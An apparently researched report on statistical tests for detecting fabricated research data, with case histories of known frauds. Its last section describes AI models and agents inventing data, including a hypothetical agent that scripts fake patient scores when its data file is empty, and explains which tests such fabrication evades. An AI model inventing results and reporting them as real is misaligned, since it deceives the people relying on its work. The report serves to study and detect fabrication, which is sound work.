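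The invented set passed the test, but this is weak evidence against the test because the set had only fifty values. If the digits keep the same proportions, the chi-squared score grows with the size of the dataset. The digits in the example above, which scored 36.3 with 200 values, would score only about 9 with fifty and would pass. But a larger sample doesn't help with the false alarms, because unevenness caused by rounding or conversion is real and becomes more statistically significant as the data grow.

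A better safeguard is to compare the suspect numbers with trustworthy ones from the same source. In one ORI case, a researcher's notebook contained both fabricated radioactivity counts and genuine ones backed by the machine's printed tapes. The final digits were significantly uneven only in the fabricated counts. Walter and Richards argue that without such a comparison, investigators cannot tell whether uneven digits have some other cause.

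*Statistical Forensics*, a page of technical advice for misconduct investigators, describes data that were handwritten to three decimal places but have four in the spreadsheet, with the fourth always 0 or 5. This suggests that someone halved the real values. For example, half of 0.413 is 0.2065, and half of 0.412 is 0.2060. But averaging two genuine readings would produce the same pattern, so the investigator also needs to know how the laboratory processed its data.

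In many collections of real quantities, such as the lengths of rivers or the populations of towns, first digits follow Benford's law, under which the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d). That share is 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2, and 4.6% for 9. Growth gives some intuition for why. A town of 1,000 people has to double before its population begins with a 2, whereas a town of 9,000 reaches 10,000 after growing by 11%. If towns grow at a steady rate, their populations will begin with a 1 for much longer than with a 9.

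The imbalance shrinks in later digits. As a second digit, 0 has a share of 12.0% and 9 has 8.5%. As a third digit, their shares are 10.2% and 9.8%. This is another reason to expect nearly uniform final digits in three- or four-digit numbers.

To apply the law, an investigator counts the leading digits and compares them with the expected shares, again with a chi-squared test. A person who doesn't know the law is expected to spread the leading digits too evenly, but the evidence for this is mixed. According to Crone and Green, the law did not detect the fabrications when volunteers wrote down arbitrary numbers, but it did when they made up regression coefficients, which describe how strongly one variable depends on another.

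Benford's law applies only to amounts that range over several powers of ten. It doesn't apply to the heights of adults in centimetres, nearly all of which begin with 1, or to a set of accuracies between 70% and 95%, none of which do. Crone and Green advise at least 250 values with little rounding, preferably ranging from 1 to 100,000, and exclude data that follow a bell curve. They conclude that psychology data rarely meet these conditions. Changing units can distort a last-digit test but doesn't affect a Benford test, because data that follow the law in miles also follow it in kilometres.

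Anyone who knows Benford's law can invent numbers that follow it. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues, 2025) develops tests aimed at traders who deliberately make the figures in their customs declarations fit the pattern. The tests are meant to show where inspectors should look more closely, not to identify fabrication with certainty.

### Groups that are too alike

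A randomised trial assigns patients to groups by chance, so the groups will differ slightly in average age, weight and blood pressure before the treatment starts, and occasionally they will differ a lot. A person who makes up a trial may forget this and make the groups too similar. The anaesthetist John Carlisle developed a method to detect such groups from the table of patients' characteristics in most trial reports.

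For each characteristic, such as age, the investigator uses each group's mean, standard deviation and size to compute a p-value for the difference between the groups. A p-value close to 1 means that the groups are almost identical on that characteristic. If participants were assigned to groups at random, the p-values for different characteristics should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of them above 0.9. The investigator then combines the p-values into a single probability for the whole trial. A trial can fail the test because its groups are too alike or too different.

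The reversed Fisher method, which Crone and Green describe, can combine several unremarkable p-values into a suspicious result. For the values 0.918, 0.920 and 0.911, subtracting each from 1, taking the natural logarithms, adding them and multiplying by −2 gives 14.89. This score follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom for each p-value, six in this case, which gives a combined p-value of 0.021.

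The calculation detects p-values that are too close to 1, as they would be if someone had made the groups too alike. Crone and Green say the result means that the three p-values are excessively similar, which isn't quite right, because three values of exactly 0.5 would be even more similar, yet they would score 4.16 and pass.

Mo and colleagues report that Carlisle's method, applied to 5,087 trials with a strict threshold, flagged about 1.6% of the unretracted trials. Some of the flagged trials may be genuine. Height, weight and body mass index are closely related, so chance can make the groups look alike on all three at once, but the method counts these as separate coincidences. Some trials balance the groups on purpose, for instance by randomising men and women separately. Rounding can also make groups look more alike; for example, average ages of 53.8 and 54.3 both become 54. If a table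 mislabels standard errors as standard deviations, ordinary differences look enormous, and the trial may be flagged because its groups seem too different.

The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn applied a similar idea to standard deviations. Someone who makes up an experiment has to give the groups different means to produce a finding, but may give them all nearly the same spread. Suppose a paper reports six groups of 15 people with standard deviations of 25.1, 24.8, 25.3, 25.0, 24.9 and 25.2. Even if the true value were 25 for every group, samples this small would not match it so closely. For data on a bell curve, the standard deviation of a sample of n people typically misses the true value by about the true value divided by √(2(n − 1)). The typical miss here would be 25/√28, or about 4.7, but the six reported values vary by only about 0.2.

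A program simulates the experiment many times to find out how unlikely such similar standard deviations are. It draws six groups of 15 from populations with the same standard deviation and records how much the six sample standard deviations vary. The p-value is the share of simulations in which they were at least as alike as in the paper. Simonsohn also divided the variation by a standard error to compare studies that used different scales. A lower value of this measure, Ψ, means the standard deviations are more alike.

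Assuming that all the populations have the same standard deviation makes the test less likely to flag a paper, because real differences between them would make the sample standard deviations vary more. Other assumptions can cause false alarms when they are wrong, such as when a table repeats one pooled standard deviation for every group or the same people took part in every condition. The shape of the data can also cause a false alarm. If about half the people answer 1 and the other half answer 7, the standard deviation will be close to 3 in almost every sample.

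Simonsohn's test helped expose two social psychologists, but Crone and Green found no other published uses of it, so its false-positive rate in ordinary papers is unknown. They also warn that a fabricator could run the test before publishing and adjust the standard deviations until they pass.

### Copied blocks and missing correlations

The quickest way to fabricate rows in a dataset is to copy existing ones. A program can find the copies by comparing every pair of rows, first on all the columns and then with a few left out, in case the fabricator changed one or two values in each copy. Duplicated rows helped expose fabrication by the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel.

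Two identical rows in a dataset are more suspicious when more different rows are possible. Five survey questions with seven possible answers each allow 16,807 combinations. Among 200 people there are 19,900 pairs, so about one pair would match by chance even if every combination were equally common. In practice there will be more matches, since some people give the same answer to every question. But if each row holds six independent laboratory readings with three unpredictable digits each, there are 10¹⁸ combinations, and even a single match needs an explanation.

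Duplicate rows may have a harmless explanation. Someone may have merged the same file twice, or an export may have failed halfway and restarted. In machine learning, programmers sometimes duplicate rows from a rare category on purpose so that a model trains on more of them. This is called oversampling, and the code would show whether they did it.

Fabricators also copy images, often flipping or rotating them to disguise the reuse. Mo and colleagues describe a survey by Elisabeth Bik and colleagues, who checked more than 20,000 biomedical papers by eye and found inappropriate duplication in about 4%. At least half of these cases suggested deliberate manipulation. In others, an author may have chosen the wrong file by mistake. Programs such as ImageTwin and Proofig now search for duplicates automatically, but they don't detect invented numbers or newly generated AI images. They are also of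 little use for a paper whose only figures are charts drawn by code.

A person who invents a dataset one column at a time can make each column look realistic and still get the relationships between columns wrong. An investigator can look for this with a correlation check, which compares the correlation between two variables in the suspect dataset with the usual range in real datasets from similar studies.

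Crone and Green describe an experiment by Hartgerink and colleagues, who asked participants to fabricate data for the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while the word may spell a different colour. The researchers compared correlations between four pairs of variables in the fabricated datasets with those in real Stroop data from a large replication project. The correlations varied far more in the fabricated datasets, so an investigator should look for correlations that are too strong as well as ones that are missing.

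An unusual correlation can be genuine. For example, height and weight may be less closely related among people selected for a narrow range of heights than in the general population. The check also needs raw data from several similar studies, which may not exist for a new question. Crone and Green found no other study that had used it to detect fabrication, so its error rates in practice are unknown.

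Comparing a study with earlier ones can also reveal an effect that is too large. Crone and Green imagine a fabricated drug trial with an effect of 0.95 standard deviations, when six similar trials found effects of 0.65, 0.25, 0.32, 0.76, 0.32 and 0.21. They suggest a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which finds a significant difference. But this test only shows that the six earlier effects are typically below 0.95. Because it uses ranks, it can give the same result for any new effect larger than all six, even 0.77. A seventh trial no different from the others would still have a one in seven chance of producing the largest effect.

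Joseph Hilgard's maximal positive control sets a firmer limit on effect size. Researchers run a new experiment with a manipulation so blatant that it should produce the largest plausible effect. If the suspect study reports a larger effect from a subtler manipulation, something is probably wrong with that study. The two experiments must use the same measure and similar samples, because a difference in either could also make one effect look larger.

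## What the tests caught and missed in known fraud cases

Statistical tests have helped expose some very large frauds, but other kinds of evidence usually settled the cases. The eleven cases below come from medicine, psychology, physics, political science and economics. In several, the people involved deny inventing anything.

### Cases that began with the numbers

In 2000, the anaesthetists Peter Kranke, Christian Apfel and Norbert Roewer published a letter questioning trials by Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist who studied nausea after surgery. Side effects were almost equally common in all of Fujii's treatment groups, which should rarely happen by chance. The effects of the drug granisetron were also implausibly large. Apfel told Retraction Watch (2012), a news site that tracks withdrawn papers, that Fujii's studies made it look three times as effective as any other drug against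 nausea. Apfel wrote to the American and Japanese drug regulators and to the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists, but received at most a brief acknowledgement. Fujii kept publishing until 2011.

In March 2012, John Carlisle analysed 168 of Fujii's trials with an early version of the method that compares patient groups at the start of a trial. Of 33 variables, 28 didn't fit what chance would produce, with odds ranging from 1 in 25 to less than 1 in 10³³. Some of these odds were exaggerated. A corrected method found 60 of 158 trials improbable at the 1-in-100 level, down from 86 under the old method but still far more than the one or two that chance alone would produce.

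By then Toho University had dismissed Fujii over studies that lacked ethical approval. The Japanese society set up a committee, which interviewed co-authors and looked for notebooks and patient records. It concluded that Fujii had faked 172 papers between 1993 and 2011 (Dyer, 2012, *Japanese doctor is heading for record number of retracted research papers*). Fujii had never seen the patients in them, according to Akst in *Anesthesiologist Fabricates 172 Papers*. The science magazine Nautilus reports that only three of the 212 papers the committee examined were clearly reliable.

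A 2016 analysis using Carlisle's method helped prompt an inquiry into Fujii's co-author Yuhji Saitoh, which found clear ethics violations in ten of about 40 papers, according to Retraction Watch (2017). The method also flagged trials by a group led by the surgeon Mario Schietroma. Journals retracted these papers only after the World Health Organization had used them in its guidelines on giving oxygen around surgery, according to the Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials*.

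The psychologists Dirk Smeesters and Lawrence Sanna came under suspicion because of Uri Simonsohn's test for standard deviations that are too alike. Sanna had reported that people behave more generously at higher elevations. His group means differed, but the standard deviations were nearly identical. Only 15 of 100,000 simulated experiments produced standard deviations that similar. For a Smeesters study, 21 of 100,000 did.

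Smeesters admitted to leaving out data to make results significant and said this was common in psychology. When a university committee wanted to check whether the data were also invented, Smeesters said the data had been lost when a home computer failed. Smeesters later resigned. Sanna also resigned, and journals retracted five of his papers. Crone and Green take this as a sign that Sanna was probably responsible, though a resignation isn't an official finding. Simonsohn also had doubts about a third researcher, but the original data were unavailable and the case remained unresolved.

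In a 2012 paper on honesty, the psychologist Dan Ariely and four co-authors, including Francesca Gino, reported that customers of a car insurer declared more miles if they signed an honesty statement at the top of the form instead of the bottom. In 2021, Simonsohn and two colleagues, who run the blog Data Colada, published an analysis of the data that they had done with anonymous researchers. The distances driven were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, with none higher, whereas real drivers' distances cluster around a typical value. Half of the rows were in a different font and looked like copies of the other half with small random numbers added.

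The final digits of the second readings were suspicious because they were too evenly distributed. People often round a reading when they copy it from their dashboard, and the customers' first readings had many round numbers, but the second readings had no such excess. A last-digit test would therefore have flagged the plausible first readings and passed the invented second ones. The journal retracted the paper, and its authors accept that the data were false, but who falsified them is still disputed. Ariely says the file came from the insurer, and the insurer says somebody altered its data afterwards. According to Ariely, an inquiry at Duke University found no evidence that he had falsified data or knowingly used false data.

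### Cases that began with a tip or a failed check

The Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel gave students and collaborators data he claimed to have collected himself. In 2011, three young researchers who had noticed anomalies, including duplicated rows, reported him to their head of department at Tilburg University, and he confessed. Investigators at three universities found invented data in 55 of his publications and in ten doctoral theses by his students. Their statistical work came after the confession and helped establish the extent of the fraud.

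Readers could have caught some of Stapel's fabrication earlier from the published papers. *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication* (Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen, 2016) reproduces a table that Stapel published in 2008. Fifteen of its 32 cells contain duplicated values, which a simple program could have flagged.

Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported a series of breakthroughs in molecular electronics. In 2002, other physicists noticed, without needing a formal test, that his papers showed the same curve for different experiments, down to the random noise. An outside committee examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16. Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of the raw data files, saying that the computer lacked storage space. He admitted mistakes but insisted that the effects were real.

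In December 2014, the graduate student Michael LaCour and the political scientist Donald Green reported that a short conversation with a gay canvasser could change voters' views on same-sex marriage for months. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried to extend the study but got far lower response rates. They contacted the survey company that LaCour had named, which knew nothing of the project. They and Peter Aronow showed that LaCour's starting data closely matched an existing national survey. LaCour said the raw data had been deleted and admitted making false statements about funding and payments, but stood by the findings. *Science* retracted the paper in May 2015 at Green's request and against LaCour's wishes.

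Brian Wansink, who ran Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab, drew attention in 2016 with a blog post praising a visiting student for getting several papers out of a failed study. Critics who applied GRIM and GRIMMER to four of the lab's papers found at least 150 inconsistencies and impossible values, Crone and Green report. For another study, SPRITE suggested that some children aged three to five must have eaten 46 or more carrots. Cornell found in 2018 that Wansink had misreported data and failed to preserve records, among other faults. Wansink denied fraud. Journals have retracted at least 15 of the lab's papers, six of them after Cornell said it couldn't vouch for the results without the original data.

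The case against Francesca Gino, then at Harvard Business School, rests on evidence in data files. Zoé Ziani, a graduate student, had questioned Gino's research before the bloggers at Data Colada took concerns about four papers to Harvard in 2021. An Excel file records the order in which Excel calculates its formulas. In one of Gino's files, that order suggested that someone had moved rows between experimental groups in a way that favoured the hypothesis. A firm working for Harvard compared earlier versions of the data with the published ones and found discrepancies. Harvard concluded that Gino had committed misconduct and revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies falsifying data and has sued the university.

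In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 COVID-19 patients that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. The data came from a small company, Surgisphere. Within days, readers noticed that the study listed more deaths in Australia than the country had officially recorded. Surgisphere refused to give independent auditors the patient data, citing confidentiality. *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published another study based on Surgisphere data, retracted their papers on 4 June. The co-authors said they could "no longer vouch" for the data. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, calls this illogical, presumably because they hadn't been able to vouch for the data before publication either.

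The most recent case is a November 2024 preprint by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials after they began using an AI tool. In January 2025, a computer scientist raised doubts with two MIT economists who had praised the work, and the economists alerted the university. In May, MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. It cited student privacy and didn't publish its review, so outsiders can't tell which evidence was decisive.

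| Case | What raised suspicion | What settled it, if anything | Years from paper to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujii | Results too uniform and too strong | Inquiry concluded that he never saw the patients | 19, including 12 after the first warning |
| Smeesters | Results too close to predictions | Missing raw data, resignation | About 1 |
| Sanna | Standard deviations too alike | Resignation, retractions | About 1 |
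| Insurance data | Implausible spread of mileages | Retraction; culprit disputed | 9 |
| Stapel | Junior colleagues' report | Confession | At least 7 |
| Schön | Same noise in different experiments | Duplicated data, missing records | 4 |
| LaCour | Failed attempt to extend the study | Survey company's denial, missing raw data | Under 1 |
| Wansink | His own blog post | University finding, missing raw data | Up to 13 |
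| Gino | Graduate student's doubts | University finding, which she disputes | Up to 11 |
| Surgisphere | More deaths than official counts | Company withheld the data | Under 1 |
| MIT preprint | Outsider's questions | Unpublished university review | Under 1 |

Statistics raised the first serious doubts in four of the eleven cases: Fujii, Smeesters, Sanna and the insurance data. In the Stapel, LaCour and Wansink cases, they confirmed or extended a suspicion that began another way. In five cases (Smeesters, Schön, LaCour, Wansink and Surgisphere), the researchers or the company couldn't or wouldn't produce the original data. A lost file doesn't prove fraud, since computers do break down, but without the data a researcher can't explain a suspicious pattern.

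A statistical case can stall when there is no confession and no records are missing. Crone and Green describe a 50-page report by Nick Brown and James Heathers on anomalies in ten studies by the French psychologist Nicolas Guéguen. His university called for two papers to be retracted, but four years after the original complaint, journals had retracted one.

Most of the delay came before anyone in authority investigated. The inquiry into Fujii took a few months, but it began twelve years after the first published warning. Across all retracted papers, the average time from publication to retraction is about 34 months, according to Mo and colleagues, and for serial offenders it can be more than a decade.

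### Screening 5,087 published trials

Investigators chose the cases above because something already looked wrong. Carlisle later applied the test to every randomised trial that eight journals published between 2000 and 2015 (*Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling*, 2017). With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the test flagged only 8 of the 72 retracted trials (11%), seven of them by Fujii. It also flagged 82 of the 5,015 trials that had not been retracted.

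A much looser threshold, which 10% of honest trials should cross, flagged 43% of the retracted trials and 15% of the others. Neither pair of figures gives the test's true sensitivity and false-positive rate, because journals had retracted some of the 72 trials for lack of ethical approval, which doesn't necessarily affect the data, and some of the 5,015 others may be undiscovered frauds. Still, the test could easily miss a single fabricated trial, even though it helped expose Fujii when applied to 168 of his.

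Looking for authors with at least two improbable trials worked better, though it also raised more doubtful flags. At a threshold of 1 in 100, it identified three authors with retracted trials: Fujii, Joachim Boldt and Scott Reuben. It also flagged 21 authors of 65 unretracted trials. According to Retraction Watch (2017), Carlisle couldn't tell whether the suspect data came from misconduct or sloppiness. John Loadsman and Timothy McCulloch, who wrote an accompanying editorial, thought dishonest authors could evade the test quite easily. The journal's editor, Andrew Klein, replied that people still submit plagiarised papers even though plagiarism-detection software is freely available.

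One of the flagged trials was PREDIMED, the most influential trial of the Mediterranean diet. Its baseline data had a probability below 10⁻²¹, far below the threshold. The cause was faulty randomisation. Some participants had been assigned the same diet as others in their household, and one site had assigned whole clinics instead of individual patients. *A Mediterranean diet trial's retraction and republication leaves a trail of questions* (Bastian, 2018) reports that such problems affected 21% of the participants. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the paper in 2018 and published a new version with corrected analyses. The test had found a real fault, but even such an extreme probability didn't mean that anyone had invented data.

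### What the raw data revealed at *Anaesthesia*

Carlisle was also an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, and he checked all 526 randomised trials submitted to it from February 2017 to March 2020. For 153 of them, he obtained the spreadsheet with each patient's measurements. He found false data in 67 of those trials (44%), compared with 6 of the 373 for which he saw just the paper and its summary statistics (2%).

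The two groups weren't alike, however. Until March 2019, Carlisle mostly requested spreadsheets for trials that already looked suspicious. After that, the journal routinely asked for them from the countries that submitted the most papers. It is fairer to compare all submissions before and after the change: the share in which he found false data rose from 4% (12 of 314) to 29% (61 of 212). Authors probably didn't suddenly become that much less honest, so most of the increase probably came from seeing the raw data.

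In his audit, Carlisle counted duplicated rows, impossible values and wrong calculations as false data, whether deliberate or not. He called a trial a "zombie" if its false data were bad enough to destroy his trust in it, and put 40 of the 153 trials (26%) in this category. The category covers incompetence as well as lying, although Mo and colleagues describe these trials as fabricated. Carlisle also classified the trials alone, and he judged some more harshly because of their authors' earlier submissions.

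The test of patients' characteristics missed most of the false data that the spreadsheets revealed. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had a probability above 1 in 100 and so looked unremarkable. The test flagged 25 trials at that level, of which 12 had false data. Its sensitivity was therefore about 16%, and even this may be too high, since Carlisle often asked for a spreadsheet because the probability was low.

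Summary statistics were occasionally enough to expose the fraud. One paper gave 32 rates, such as 26 out of 100 patients, and the count (26 in this example) was even every time. If odd and even counts are equally likely and the rates are independent, the chance of this is about 1 in 4 billion. In another paper, 21 of 23 p-values were wrong.

Detecting fabrication was not easy even with the raw data. Carlisle spent hours editing one trial before noticing, at its fourth revision, that sequences of numbers repeated within a column. The trial's authors said an uncredited medical student had made up the data. *Anaesthesia* published another trial before asking for its spreadsheet, which had 536 rows and 91 columns. Carlisle found copied blocks only after sorting the rows by age, height and weight, and the analysis took more than 24 hours.

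### Researchers who fabricated data on request

Measuring how well a test works requires knowing which data are false. For *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019), Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues therefore paid researchers to invent data. They offered a bonus for the fabrications that were hardest to detect and didn't reveal which tests they would use.

In the first experiment, 39 psychologists made up means and standard deviations for four studies of anchoring, in which an arbitrary number influences people's estimates. In the second, 28 researchers made up results for individual participants in the Stroop task. The comparison data came from replication projects in which 36 laboratories ran the anchoring studies and 21 ran the Stroop task. The table gives the AUROC of each test (0.5 is chance).

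| Test | Invented summary statistics | Invented individual results |
|---|---|---|
| p-values too close to 1 | 0.50–0.52 | Not used |
| Standard deviations too alike | 0.76–0.83 | 1.00 |
| Effect too large | 0.73–0.76 | 0.98 |
| Unusual correlations | Not used | 0.55–0.83 |
| Last digits | Not used | 0.38–0.51 |
| Benford's law | Not used | 0.02–0.55 |

Both digit tests failed to distinguish invented data from real data. The last digits that researchers invented were about as evenly distributed as the real ones, and their invented average reaction times fitted Benford's law better than the genuine ones did. The simplest and most useful clue was effect size, which fabricators exaggerated. In the anchoring studies, the typical invented effect was a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.66 in the real data.

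The high scores for standard deviations in the table call for some caution, because they come from an analysis that the researchers tried only after the planned one had done poorly. In the first experiment, the planned analysis wrongly assumed that all the groups had the same true spread. One version of it scored only 0.26, and the other scored 0.54 and flagged every dataset, real or invented. The later analysis allowed the spread to differ between groups. At a strict threshold, it caught 9 of the 39 fabrications and flagged none of the genuine datasets.

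In the second experiment, the test ranked every invented dataset as more suspicious than every real one. But the usual cut-off for significance would have flagged all 21 real datasets too. The ranking was useful only because the researchers could compare it with real Stroop data to work out where the cut-off should be.

Some participants used a random-number generator. In the anchoring experiment, their effects were harder to tell from real ones, with an average AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.80 for the others. In the Stroop experiment, using a generator made no consistent difference. The anchoring result is only suggestive, because just 11 people used a generator and they chose to do so themselves.

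### The frauds nobody found

The test for p-values too close to 1 is closely related to the method that exposed Fujii, but it did no better than chance on the invented anchoring studies. This is partly because it was applied to only four p-values at a time, while Carlisle had 168 trials. Another reason is that Fujii became famous because his data had the fault that the method detects, and a fabricator whose data lacked that fault would be less likely to become a known case.

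Known fraud cases can't show what share of fraud the tests detect, because they leave out the frauds nobody discovered. Suppose that 100 researchers invent data. Statistical tests expose ten of them, colleagues report another five, and nobody finds the other 85. Someone who studied only the 15 known cases might conclude that tests detect two thirds of fraud, when the true figure is 10%. Surveys suggest that many frauds go undiscovered. About 2% of scientists admit to misconduct, which would amount to thousands of people in the United States and the Netherlands alone. But according to Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues, the two countries together see only about a dozen public cases a year.

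Paying volunteers to fabricate data avoids the problem, but they may work less carefully than someone whose career depends on the result. Checking every submission, as Carlisle did, removes the need for a tip-off, but the count still includes only the false data the checker notices. Carlisle knew he had missed some, because he sometimes found more when he opened a spreadsheet a second or third time.

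## Whether data invented by an AI passes tests built on human habits

Most of the tests above detect shortcuts people take when they make up numbers, such as copying rows, favouring certain digits or making groups too alike. A language model has other habits, and it often uses a program to invent the numbers. Whether its false data pass therefore depends mainly on how it produced them. It can write the numbers directly as text, write a script that draws them at random, or report a real number from one experiment as the result of another.

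| Test | Written as text | Drawn by a script | Real number in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIM, GRIMMER, statcheck | Can fail | Pass | Pass, unless the sample size or test statistic no longer fits |
| Last digits | Depends on the model and the range | Usually pass | Pass |
| Benford's law | May pass | Depends on the formula in the script | Pass if the original data do |
| Groups or standard deviations too alike | Unknown | Usually pass | Pass |
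| Duplicate search | Unknown | Usually pass | Fail if one file stands in for two |
| Correlation check | Often fail | Often fail | Pass |

### Numbers written as text

A language model writes a number piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation each time, so its digits reflect the text it learned from. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, examined a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text and found that its digits closely follow Benford's law. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contain every digit equally often, and the models wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of the correct 10%, and 8 and 9 were much too rare. When an answer was wrong, its first wrong digit was even more likely to be small.

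This bias could help false data pass a Benford test, because a model trained on ordinary text favours small leading digits. The bias would also be hard to detect in a last-digit test. Among 200 values, a digit that appears 12% of the time occurs about 24 times instead of the expected 20, which adds only 0.8 to a chi-squared score that must exceed 16.9 to flag the data. But Shao and colleagues measured answers to arithmetic problems, and a model that invents a number has no correct answer to constrain it.

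The preferences are far stronger when a model has to pick a number at random. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, starting afresh each time. It answered 42 in 78% of the calls. For a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of the calls. When the researchers ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of the calls. Models from five other families also favoured particular numbers, including 73, 47 and 53.

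Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to make this worse. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared models before and after this training, and in all 15 usable pairs the tuned model's choices were less even. Jang and colleagues found the same in three pairs. They scored how far the answers were from the requested distribution, with 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. The untuned models averaged about 0.2, and the tuned ones between 0.34 and 0.54.

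Separate calls are a poor stand-in for a fabricated dataset, however, because a model that writes 200 values in one response can adjust each value to the ones before it. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions both ways. With one number per call, ten of the models failed on every distribution. With 1,000 numbers in a single response, the median model still passed on only 7% of the distributions.

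In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), however, most models chose almost perfectly evenly when asked for random four-digit PINs. When asked for whole numbers from −10 to 10, most favoured ±3 and ±7. Kimi K2.5 chose fairly evenly when prompted in English but gave the same answer every time when prompted in Chinese. A four-digit laboratory reading is more like a PIN than a pick from 1 to 10, so the last-digit test could easily miss readings that a model typed out. This is a guess, though, because none of these experiments had models produce measurements.

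Models are much better at describing a distribution than at drawing from it. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution in a single answer, it gave the right proportions. A model may therefore produce a believable table of means and standard deviations more easily than believable raw data.

GRIM and statcheck work as well on invented numbers that an AI typed into a table as on numbers that a person invented, but they have little to check when a paper reports only accuracies on large test sets.

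*TAB-AUDIT* compared tables from 976 language-processing papers, written for the study by GPT-4o with results from experiments that never took place, with tables from 1,012 recent human papers on similar topics. Another language model rated the predictability of the words and numbers in each table separately. The fabricated tables had conventional headings and row labels, but their numbers were unusual for that kind of table. The numbers were also tidier than those in real tables, with more repeated values, more columns that rose or fell steadily, and fewer decimal places.

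A classifier that combined these signs reached an AUROC of 0.987, which fell to 0.883 on papers by a newer model, GPT-5.2. The drop is much worse in practice than these figures suggest, because with the cut-off set to flag about 5% of human papers, the classifier caught 93.3% of the fabricated papers by GPT-4o but only 21.8% of those by GPT-5.2. Human readers scored 0.66 on GPT-4o's tables, but this result comes from only three doctoral students, who saw just 50 tables without the surrounding papers.

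All the papers by AI in the comparison were false, so the classifier may have learned partly to recognise tables that a model wrote, whether or not the results in them are real. Before anyone uses it on agents' papers, it needs testing on papers that a model wrote about experiments it really ran.

### Numbers drawn by a script

An agent that can run code can generate numbers with a script instead of picking them itself. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that models sample badly in plain text, but that stronger ones can produce good random numbers with tools. Summary statistics that a script computes from such numbers pass GRIM, GRIMMER and statcheck. If the script draws two groups of patients from the same distribution, the groups differ by about as much as expected by chance, so Carlisle's method doesn't flag them.

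Even when a model generates data with a script, it may use a favourite number as the seed. Programmers usually give a random-number generator this fixed starting value so that the script produces the same numbers every time. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* points out that a model writing such a script has to choose the seed itself. An investigator who guessed the seed, the generator and the order of the draws could recreate the whole dataset, which would be very strong evidence of fabrication. None of the studies here tried this, and one wrong guess about the script would make it fail.

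Suppose an agent has to report on 200 patients who take a mobility test before and after treatment, but the data file is empty. It writes a script that draws 200 scores around an average of 60 and another 200 around an average of 68, both with a standard deviation of 10, and rounds them to one decimal place. Each final digit appears about 20 times in each column. At the usual 5% threshold, a column like this fails the last-digit test one time in 20, the same as honest data. However, a simple script usually doesn't link variables, so here a patient's score after treatment is unrelated to their score before it.

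But the script drew each patient's second score without using the first, so the correlation between the two columns will be near 0. Its standard error is 1/√199, or about 0.07, so it will nearly always be between −0.14 and 0.14. Real patients who do well before treatment tend to do well afterwards. If the true correlation is 0.6, a sample of 200 will usually give a correlation between 0.50 and 0.68. These ranges are so far apart that calculating the correlation is enough to expose the false data.

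Sometimes the paper alone is enough. The standard deviation of the patients' changes depends on the correlation r:

s²(change) = s²(before) + s²(after) − 2 × r × s(before) × s(after)

If two scores each have a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation of their difference is √(10² + 10² − 2r × 10 × 10), where r is the correlation between them. This gives √200, or 14.1, if the scores are independent, and √80, or 8.9, if their correlation is 0.6. If a paper reports all three standard deviations, a reader can solve for r without seeing any patient's data, but needs similar real data to judge whether r is plausible.

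### Invented patients

In 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare had GPT-4, with a tool for data analysis, invent a trial of two kinds of cornea transplant in 160 men and 140 women. As they had requested, the data showed that one operation was better, although a real trial with 77 patients had found similar results for both. At *Nature*'s request, the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu examined the invented trial. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024), they found that many patients' names didn't match their sex, that too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and that eye measurements before and after the operation were unrelated.

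The apparent human-style preference for certain digits in the ages may come partly from a minimum age set in a script. *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, a blog post by M. Wjst, reports that many of the patients in the same data were exactly 17. A script that raised all lower ages to 17 would produce this excess. That might explain some of the ages ending in 7, but not those ending in 8.

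Wjst also found operations recorded at weekends, which is unlikely for planned surgery, and no missing values. The second and third digits of two variables were unevenly distributed. But Wjst disagreed with Wilkinson and Lu about the lack of correlation between the measurements, and did not expect vision before and after the operation to be closely related. A correlation near zero is strong evidence of fabrication for some measurements but ordinary for others, and people with experience of such data disagreed about which was true here.

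In a later, larger study that Wjst joined, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies and ran 304 checks on them. The data failed 103 (33.9%). All 12 datasets had mismatched names and sexes, first visits at weekends, and correlations below 0.1 between some variables that should have been related. Nine had errors in the patients' ages. Seven had suspicious patterns in the last digits, so data from a model with access to code don't always pass even that test.

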